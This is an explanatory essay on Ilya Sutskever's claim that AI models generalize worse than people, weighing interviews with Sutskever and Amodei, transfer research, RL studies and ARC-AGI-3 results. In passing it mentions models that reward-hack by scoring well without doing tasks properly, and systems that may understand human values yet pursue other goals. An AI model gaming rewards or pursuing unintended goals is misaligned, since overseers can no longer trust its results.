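# Sutskever's thesis that AI models generalize much worse than people

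## What Sutskever claimed

Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, believes that today's AI models, despite their high test scores, apply what they learn to new situations far less well than people do. In 2012 he co-wrote AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field that large neural networks were worth building. He later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence.

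Sutskever set out this view in a 90-minute conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November 2025. He had worked on the GPT models, whose success persuaded the industry to keep enlarging its training runs. In the conversation, he described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that was giving way to an "age of research".

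Language models acquire most of their abilities in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Given "The capital of France is", it produces a guess, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make "Paris" more likely next time. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts its weights according to a score for the result. A model repairing a broken program, for instance, might be rewarded if the repaired version passes its tests. In the simple form of RL that Sutskever described, that one final score is the training signal for every step the model took. Generalization means performing well on cases or tasks that differ from those in the training. For example, a model has generalized if it was trained to add only two-digit numbers but can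 also add five-digit numbers correctly.

### Three claims in one sentence

Sutskever raised the thesis almost as an aside, during a discussion of value functions, which estimate how well a task is likely to turn out before it is finished. He thought value functions would make RL more efficient, but added that anything one can do with them one can also do without them, only more slowly. He thought the most fundamental point was that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "super obvious".

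Patel split the remark into two questions. The first is why models need so much more data than people. This is a question of sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The second is why models can't be taught the way people are. A mentor shows young researchers code, talks through problems and lets them pick up a way of thinking, without having to build a curriculum of automatically scored tasks. A model in RL needs something like that curriculum. Patel linked this second question to continual learning, the ability to keep learning lasting skills and knowledge after deployment.

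A few minutes later, Sutskever made a third claim, about robustness, meaning the ability to keep performing reliably when conditions change or are unfamiliar. Patel was listing what is odd about a teenager learning to drive (few samples, no scored task) and wondered whether the learning was also more robust. "Much more robust," Sutskever answered, and he called the robustness of people "really staggering".

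One of these claims can be true while another is false. A robot arm might need a million simulated attempts to learn to stack cups but then be able to stack them on any table in any light, which would make it data-hungry but robust. A language model might learn a new file format quickly, from two examples, but be brittle enough to mangle the third file because a column has moved. So evidence that models need too much data does not show that they are fragile, and a model that learned from conversation as an apprentice does might still need a huge amount of text first. Patel suggested that his two questions were related and later asked for a single explanation of all the human advantages, which Sutskever believes exists.

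### The argument

He never laid it out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Models do very well on hard evals (his word for benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models), yet their economic effect lags far behind their scores, and they make elementary mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another.
2. Companies choose their RL tasks partly with the evals in mind. That would explain the gap if models also generalize poorly, so that training for the test improves the test score and little else.
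3. People do better. They reach dependable skill from far less data and without a scored task, and they do so even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.
4. People must therefore have a better way of learning. Since they are physical systems, some learning principle exists that current training lacks and that machines could use.

Sutskever was tentative about the second step. He said he was "not sure" what caused the strange mistakes, and he offered what he called a more whimsical explanation, that RL may make models too single-minded to manage basic things. If that were the main cause, companies might remove many of the errors by changing how they run RL, without anyone discovering a new principle of learning.

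The fourth step is the most important to the argument and has the least support. The existence of human learning proves that such learning is possible, but not that it rests on one principle rather than a dozen mechanisms that happen to work well together, or that a principle found in brains would run efficiently on computer chips. When Patel asked how training would have to change, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and that this was one he could not discuss.

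### What he conceded

Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving rather than hit a wall soon. He said they "will go some distance and then peter out" without becoming "it", by which he meant a system that learns as a person does. In his view, nobody yet knows how to build that system, and a lot "hinges on understanding reliable generalization". He thought that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He also thought that even companies that stalled might earn "stupendous" revenue, though perhaps not profits.

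Within days of the interview, Sutskever posted a clarification on X. He said that scaling the current technology will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports this in an update of 28 November and describes it as walking back his comments about the end of scaling. That description fits his wording in the interview, where he said "peter out" and, when Patel spoke of the current approach stalling, adopted the word and described what stalling would look like. But he had also said in the interview that the methods would go on improving, so the substance of his position changed less than the description suggests. Both times, he claimed that more of the present recipe will not produce what is missing. This thesis is harder to refute than the headline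 version, because it predicts that models will keep improving.

He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, would take "like 5 to 20" years, which from the date of the interview means between late 2030 and 2045. He did not explain how he arrived at the range.

He also said that human neurons may "do more compute than we think", which could undermine the inference to a learning principle. If they do, and if it matters, part of the human advantage would come from processing power, and a machine with the right learning method might still fall short because its hardware is too weak. Sutskever said only that this would make things "more difficult", and he maintained that the human case points to some machine-learning principle regardless. A sceptic could fairly reply that the more of the gap neurons explain, the less is left for the principle to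 explain.

### Why he thinks it matters

Sutskever's picture of superintelligence depends on the thesis, because he imagines a very fast learner rather than a machine that already knows every job. He blamed the more common picture on two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training". "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, became popular as a response to "narrow AI", such as the chess programs that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else. Pre-training then made models better at nearly everything at once, which encouraged people to expect a finished, all-purpose mind. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" and have it learn programming or medicine by trial and error during deployment.

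Patel argued that copies of a human-like learner could each take a different job and then merge what they had learned, which people cannot do. The merged model would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but he expected competition to push companies into separate niches. A firm that had spent heavily on mastering litigation, for example, would be hard to catch in that field. Patel objected that a single company with a human-like learner could put a copy to work on every job in the economy. Sutskever granted that the argument was valid but said his strong intuition was that this would not happen.

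Sutskever briefly linked generalization to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. He suggested that alignment is hard partly because a system's ability to learn human values and its ability to optimize them are both fragile, and he asked whether these weaknesses were not "all instances of unreliable generalization". The point about learning is easy to follow. A system that has learned from examples what people approve of will eventually meet a situation unlike any of them, and what it does there depends on how it generalizes. If it generalizes badly, it may do something that nobody would have approved.

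The second half is harder, because a system might understand very well what people value, even in strange situations, and still pursue something else. Sutskever did not explain why better generalization would prevent that. Better generalization would also worsen the problem he had described a little earlier, when he said that "the whole problem is the power". A system that generalized as well as people do would be far more powerful than present models, whether or not its values had generalized along with its skills. He called the question of what would happen if generalization were much better "right now still unanswerable".

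### SSI's stake and its record

Outsiders can test whether models generalize worse than people, but not whether Sutskever has a promising idea about the reason, because he will not describe it. His secrecy is as consistent with having no such idea as with protecting a good one. He also has an interest in being believed. At the time of the interview SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI would therefore be in a better position if ideas mattered more than scale.

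Sutskever argued that the gap in research compute between SSI and larger companies is smaller than it looks, because much of what those companies spend goes on running models for customers and on product work. He also said that proving an idea need not take the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. This is a reasonable defence of SSI's chances, but it doesn't make his idea testable. Neither does his account of how he chooses research directions, in which a "top-down belief" about how AI should work "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". He did describe SSI modestly, as an attempt to find out whether some promising ideas are correct.

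*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* makes a broader complaint, that for most of the interview Sutskever talks as if it were proven that such machines will arrive, and soon, although he concedes that nobody knows how to build them. The complaint is half right, because human learning does give him grounds for thinking such a machine is possible, but not for predicting when it will arrive.

In a joint announcement with SSI on 27 July, NVIDIA (2026) disclosed an investment in the company and a long-term partnership that would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. NVIDIA said it had made the deal after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, and Sutskever said the company now had research "worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA's decision to invest after seeing the research is some evidence of its promise, but NVIDIA also stands to gain from selling chips to SSI. Globes' *SSI could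 be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the investment at about $5 billion and said SSI would probably repay it by buying processors. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had raised more than $7 billion but had yet to release a notable model or research paper.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) traced expectations of an imminent launch to Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an SSI investor. Baker said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI backer, posted that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or its maker.

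Rumours about the design followed. Globes reported one version, in which the model's weights change while it reads a document, so that it keeps what it has read. Existing models hold a document only in the prompt and lose it when the conversation ends. SSI confirmed none of this. Even if the rumour is accurate, it concerns continual learning, and a model could retain everything it reads while still needing enormous amounts of data and failing in unfamiliar conditions. Globes expected the launch within days of 26 August, but no report of a release had appeared by early December 2026.

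## Test scores, useful work and the two students

Sutskever illustrates the gap between high test scores and useful work with an ordinary programming session. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model fixes the second bug but brings back the first. The two bugs can keep alternating this way. He gave no figure for how often this happens.

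Besides his whimsical explanation, that RL makes models too single-minded, Sutskever gave one based on how companies choose their RL environments (tasks with a way of scoring them). Companies don't have to choose data for pre-training, because the model trains on all the text there is, but they do have to choose environments for RL. Sutskever has heard that every company has teams that only produce new environments. These teams want good scores on launch day, so they look for training that would help with the benchmarks, perhaps without noticing that they do it. Patel said the real reward hackers are the researchers, comparing them to models that find a way to score well without doing the task properly.

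Choosing training environments that resemble benchmarks makes scores misleading only if models generalize poorly. If training on thousands of benchmark-like tasks made a model a better programmer in general, its usefulness would rise along with its score. Sutskever's explanation therefore depends on weak generalization and can't be evidence for it.

### The two students

Patel asked why becoming superhuman at coding contests would not make a model a more tasteful programmer in general. Sutskever answered by comparing two students. The first decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the proof techniques and gets to the top. The second finds contests fun, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are like the first student "but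 even more", because companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

A made-up formula shows what is right about the comparison of the two students. Suppose a contest score equals ability plus 10 × log10(hours of practice), so each tenfold increase in practice adds 10 points. Then 10,000 hours of practice adds 40 points and 100 hours adds 20. If both students score 90, the one who practised for 10,000 hours has an ability of 50 and the other has an ability of 70. The more someone has practised for a test, the less ability a given score indicates.

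To predict the students' careers, we also need to know how much of their practice carries over to ordinary programming. We can call that share t and model performance at work as ability plus t × 10 × log10(hours). The students then perform at 50 and 70 if t is 0, at 70 and 80 if t is one half, and both at 90 if t is 1. The student with 100 hours is ahead whenever t is below 1, but the lead shrinks as t grows, and the analogy gives no reason why t should be small.

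It also leaves the 70 unexplained. Patel asked what the more gifted student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever replied that such people have the "it" factor. As an undergraduate, he had known a student like that. Patel then suggested that pre-training might resemble the 10,000 hours of practice, with no extra effort needed because the practice is already somewhere in the data. Sutskever said it was very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data, and that he did not think pre-training had a human analogue. So "it" is a name for whatever makes some learners better, and the analogy doesn't explain what that is or why a model would lack it.

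### Does practice carry over in people?

Psychologists have tried to measure something like t. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as chess and school mathematics. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on children who learned chess or music or trained their working memory. Music lessons seemed to improve other cognitive and academic skills by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when it did another engaging activity, which controls for placebo effects. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against an active comparison group.

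*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022), a later and larger synthesis, covered 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. It estimated average far transfer at 0.12 standard deviations before correcting for placebo effects and publication bias, and at zero afterward. Near transfer remained after controlling for placebo effects.

These results support Sutskever's guess about the students. They also support his "it", because Sala and Gobet found that chess players have better general cognitive ability than other people and concluded that more able people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it. But the results weaken his contrast between models and people. The student with 10,000 hours of practice is human, and fails to turn contest practice into general skill in much the way a model supposedly does. If people gain little outside the thing they drill, a model whose contest training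 helps only in contests has a limitation that people share. However, contest programming and professional programming have a lot in common, so the relevant case may be near transfer, where people do benefit.

*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) recounts a Google finding that once seemed to address the programming case directly. In the mid-2000s, a team there built a statistical model of which features predicted an employee's performance, and taking part in programming contests was a negative predictor. Peter Norvig of Google made the result famous and suggested that contest winners were used to producing a quick solution and moving on. He has reportedly since withdrawn the result. In an archived discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, commenters thank him for an update and refer to a larger dataset.

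Even the original result would have been weak evidence, because Google could observe only the people it had hired. *Berksons paradox* (2015) gives the example of a university that rates applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job performance and admits those whose ratings add up to at least 150. An applicant with 60 for contests needs 90 for job performance, while one with 95 for contests needs only 55. Among those admitted, contest winners will tend to look worse at the job even if the two abilities are unrelated in the population. Comparing two students with equal scores creates the same effect, because if practice and ability add up to the same total, the student who practiced more must have less ability.

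### Amodei's reply: make the training broad

In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Patel put a related objection to the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Paraphrasing the RL researcher Rich Sutton, Patel said that a system with the core of human learning would not need custom-built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that RL is following the same path that pre-training did. He said that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text (fan fiction, as he remembered it) and did not generalize well to other kinds until GPT-2 was trained on a wide scrape of the internet. GPT-2 could, for instance, continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. RL began with simple tasks such as contest mathematics, then took in programming and is now spreading to many others, and Amodei expects generalization to follow.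 He said that Anthropic builds environments to get that breadth, not to teach every skill one by one, but that he could not speak for other companies.

Experiments on smaller, open models allow a partial test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same base model on mathematics alone in two ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other was trained with RL that rewarded correct final answers. RL raised the average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8 and the score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, RL raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitation cut it to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the kind of solution. This counts against the idea that RL necessarily narrows a model. But more than half of the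 RL gain on these four tests came from one test of conversational question answering, on which the base model had scored only 10. A score that low may partly reflect how the model phrased its answers.

Answer format can produce most of an apparent gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Scoring programs often look for the answer inside a marked box. A base model tends to write "The correct answer is B" in plain text, and RL teaches it to put the B in the box, so the program credits the trained model with an answer that the base model also gave. On four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with a program that recognised answers in the box or in plain text. Format accounted for almost none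 of the gain on one pair of 32-billion-parameter models. Lyu did not rescore the models that Huan and colleagues trained. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a reported transfer gain is mostly real or mostly due to formatting.

Even when a higher test score doesn't come from better formatting, the model may not have learned a new skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on competition mathematics raised a base model's score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9. Training the same base model on open-ended chat instead, with a reward based on human preferences, raised the score to 82.3. Competition mathematics and chat are unlikely to teach the same amount of programming, so both kinds of training probably got the model to use ability it already had from pre-training. The gains in conversation differed much more. The model's win rate on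 a chat benchmark rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after the mathematics training and to 61.2 after the chat training.

If so, a model that has already had such training should gain less, and one case fits this prediction. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), mathematics RL raised a finished 4-billion-parameter assistant's score on science questions by 4.6 points, about as much as its score on mathematics. Its scores on programming and instruction following rose by at most one point, and its score for using software tools fell slightly.

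Transfer is weaker still when models act as agents, taking many steps in a simulated setting. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter agents in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The agents gained an average of 41 points in the environment where they had trained, with a range of 15 to 65, and an average of 3.4 points in the others. In the formula above, t would be about one twelfth. The effect on other environments varied widely. Training to answer questions with a search engine raised success in a simulated online shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because both tasks reward good searching. Training in a grid world called BabyAI cut success in the same shop from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. This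 is fairly close to the narrowness that Sutskever described in his whimsical explanation.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found similar damage and a simple way to reduce it. Training in the online shop cut one model's success rate at simulated household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. When they added irrelevant text to what the model saw during training, the rate fell only to 17.8%.

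None of these experiments has the breadth that Amodei has in mind. In the closest, *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues built 400 environments that each generate unlimited puzzles and check the answers. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 and then 256 of these environments, and accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose with every increase. Since even one environment can supply endless problems, the benefit came from variety, not the amount of data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) provides similar evidence. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of programming task improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real contest problems did.

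So Amodei is probably right that training on more environments helps, but it is less clear that this answers Sutskever. With more environments, any new task is more likely to resemble one of them, so accuracy on new tasks would rise even if the model's ability to generalize from each environment stayed the same. The unseen environments in Zeng and colleagues' test were also puzzles with checkable answers, like the ones in training. A company could build a widely capable system this way and still need hundreds of environments where a person needs a few. Amodei partly conceded this when he told Patel that there is "a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter".

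### Paid work and open problems in 2026

The mismatch Sutskever described in November 2025 has since shrunk on at least one direct measure. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, with two other leading models at about 21%. Benchmark progress therefore had much more to do with paid work over the following year than the 2.5% might have suggested, though the best model still falls short of the human professional's standard on more than half of the projects.

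A test by the research group Epoch AI is closer to what Sutskever meant. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks. Like the two students, these models have similar test scores but differ in the quality of their work. Epoch also found weaknesses on research tasks that a contest would seldom expose. The models relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. But the tasks come from one organisation,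 and the results do not show that differences in training caused the gap.

Mathematics is the hardest case for the analogy. A student who has memorised every known technique should do well on problems like the old ones and then get stuck. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Neither problem had a solution to copy, and many published results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the literature favoured the wrong answer.

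These models can clearly go well beyond the solutions in their training data. They generalize in the sense of solving new cases, which seems to weaken Sutskever's thesis, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually well suited to RL because a computer can check a proof, and the skill may not carry over to judging which feature a program needs. We also can't tell from the proofs how much training the models required, or whether a person would have needed less.

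### Slow adoption or weak ability?

The economic effect may also be small because companies take time to adopt even very good tools. Amodei told Patel that adoption was fast but not instant, because a firm may have to change its security permissions or rewrite old software before a model can do the work. As a sign of the speed, he said Anthropic's yearly revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

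Patel objected that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people use slow adoption as an excuse for models that can't do the job. An AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and a firm that likes one copy can have as many more as it wants. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year. If models could do the same work, he argued, companies would find them easier to take on than new staff. Amodei answered by citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An individual developer can start using it almost at once, but a large firm has to get it through legal review, security and compliance, and its leaders must justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers.

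The freelance projects support Patel's view, since no legal department restricts the model's use and the best model still fails most of the time. Evidence on programmers is more mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Slow adoption cannot fully explain these results, because the programmers were already using the tools. In February, Amodei similarly estimated that AI was writing 90% of the code at some companies, including Anthropic, but that coding models sped up the work as a whole by perhaps 15 to 20%.

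The time people need to review code and decide what to build could also hold back releases, as well as poor code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Where people still have to review the code and decide what to build, faster writing leaves more work waiting for them. Adoption also lags further behind when models improve quickly. A firm that tried agents on freelance-style projects in October 2025 and sensibly turned them down was judging models far weaker than those on sale a year later.

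Weak ability therefore probably explains part of the limited economic effect, and explained more of it in late 2025 than it does now. But even that part may not come from poor generalization. Patel said that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from his transcripts, and that he still hires people because he can't help a model improve at the work over months as he can an employee. His complaint is about continual learning, and he could have the same problem with a model that generalized very well from its training but retained nothing he had told it the week before.

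## Whether people learn from less data, and why

Measured in words, people need far less data than language models do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses an estimate that a child meets 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 26 million to 91 million by age 13. Alibaba trained its model Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so this is about 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times as many as a child who meets 100 million words, and about a million times as many as the lowest estimate for a child. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude.

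But this ratio compares how much the two learners take in, not how much they need. Qwen3 handles more than a hundred languages and can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 13-year-old can do. And a company that already has the text has little reason to leave any out, even if the model could do without it. To find out how much a model needs, researchers have to limit the text they train it on.

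The BabyLM Challenge tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Teams train models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' dataset includes a lot of transcribed speech because children mostly hear language rather than read it. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 30 entries to the first round and reports that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A childhood's worth of words is therefore enough for much of what the challenge tests. However, the winners learned by filling in missing words, which is very different from holding a conversation, and the paper notes that even models trained on thousands of times more data than a child receives do worse than people on many evaluations.

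Researchers now have a practical reason to study how models can learn from less data, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites work by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which diffusion models beat standard next-word predictors when data was scarce. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly removed parts of a text, so each pass over the same page is a different exercise. Results like this suggest that part of the gap between models and people comes from a training method that companies chose when text was plentiful.

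### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the comparison should count visual data rather than words. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second. That gives 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. At three bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.08 × 10^14 bytes, so by this count a four-year-old has had about as much data as the model.

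One reply is that most of the visual data is redundant. A child who looks at a kitchen for a minute receives about 120 million bytes, nearly all of which repeat what the first second contained. If, for illustration, we could compress the visual data a hundredfold and the text fourfold without losing anything useful, the model would have about 23 times as much data as the child. That is still a gap, but far smaller than 270,000 times. LeCun regards the redundancy as an advantage, since a learner can discover how objects behave by predicting the next moment from the last. Even so, a learner gets less from looking at a kitchen for a minute than from reading new text for a minute.

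Children born blind are harder for him to explain, because they receive none of this visual data and still learn language, some with a delay. They hear, touch and move, so they are not learning from words alone, but the 10^14 bytes cannot be what makes language learnable from so few words, and they don't contain any algebra either.

Sutskever told Patel that at five he was excited about cars and could probably recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old is mostly at home and sees little variety. LeCun's count therefore helps explain what people know about the physical world much more than what they know about language, mathematics and programming.

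### Could evolution explain the difference?

Sutskever raised evolution as an explanation and argued that it covers only part of the human advantage. Evolution may have given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible". He finds the case strong for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A robot can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but it seems to him far out of reach to train one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does. For these abilities, people may have a very good prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data on it.

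Sutskever thinks people also learn mathematics and programming well and reliably, and these skills are too recent for an inherited prior to explain in the same way. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He first included language among the recent skills, but he relied mostly on mathematics and programming. That was sensible, because people have been talking for long enough that evolution could have shaped their brains for it.

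A new skill can consist mostly of old parts. Writing is about 5,000 years old, but reading depends on much the same patch of visual cortex in nearly everyone who learns it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains that reading reuses tissue that evolved for recognising objects. Arithmetic probably builds on a rough sense of quantity that infants and many animals have. A beginner who pictures a variable as a box with something inside uses a prior about objects and containers to learn programming.

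This objection weakens Sutskever's inference but doesn't refute it. Ideas about boxes help someone get started, but they help little with infinite-dimensional spaces, where everyday intuition often misleads. The learner also has to adapt old ideas to the new task, and a general ability to do that is close to what Sutskever means by better learning. We could settle the matter by giving a model whatever a newborn starts with and seeing whether it learned algebra as quickly as a person does, but nobody knows how to specify what that is.

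It is also doubtful that people learn these subjects quickly and reliably. A student who does an hour of mathematics on 180 days a year for 12 years spends 2,160 hours on it. At ten problems an hour, that is about 20,000 problems, which is very little practice by an AI company's standards. But Sutskever's premise describes people who were taught successfully, and in the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, 31% of 15-year-olds in member countries fell short of basic proficiency in mathematics.

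Teaching also reduces how much people have to work out for themselves. Mathematicians took centuries to arrive at decimal notation and calculus, but a student learns both in a tidy order, with exercises already tested on other students. Part of what looks like efficient learning is therefore efficient instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because models train on the same textbooks, and on far more of them than any student reads. But a teacher, unlike a textbook, can notice that a particular student keeps dropping the minus sign. One well-chosen correction may be worth hundreds of random examples, and a model in pre-training can't request such corrections.

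### Amodei's comparison

Amodei accepts that models need more data than people do, but thinks pre-training is the wrong thing to compare with human learning. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his conversation with Patel, he said that a language model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. On this view, the fairer comparison is with in-context learning, in which a finished model adapts to material in its prompt without changing its weights. Amodei places that between long-term and short-term human learning, and said models are very good at it with a context of a million tokens. He added that he did not know the full answer.

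The size of the genome is a problem for the analogy between evolution and pre-training. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of the largest Qwen3 model take up about 470 gigabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on nearly as many facts as pre-training puts into a model. It could have passed on a good way of learning, since that may take very little space, and this fits Sutskever's view better than Amodei's. Amodei could answer that he is comparing how much trial and error the two processes took, not how much they store. Evolution took billions of years to produce the genome, and the figure of 100 million words for a child doesn't include any of that.

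Sutskever had considered the same analogies. He told Patel that pre-training is meant to play the role of both evolution and childhood. But he said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less but somehow knows it "much more deeply".

Patel asked why, if models already learn efficiently in context, companies build RL environments to teach them Slack, which a new employee learns on the job. Amodei's answer about breadth doesn't fully explain why the tasks are so specific. Another explanation is that a model that works out Slack in one conversation has to work it out again in the next, so it is more efficient to train the skill in once. The environments may therefore be evidence that models lack continual learning, rather than that they learn slowly within a conversation.

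### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures that kind of learning directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and assume only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents. Players have to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use what they have learned on harder levels.

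The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

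An average visitor to the testing centre would probably score below 100%, even though the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. It included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The human baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a player ranked near the middle of those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

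When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and models seldom got past the easy opening levels. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July the best verified score was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's rules as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

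The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it selected to carry forward. OpenAI's harness also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. She also warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retaining reasoning and condensing the history made a large difference to GPT-5.6's scores.

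The more generous harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the following scores, the latest as of early December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
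| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
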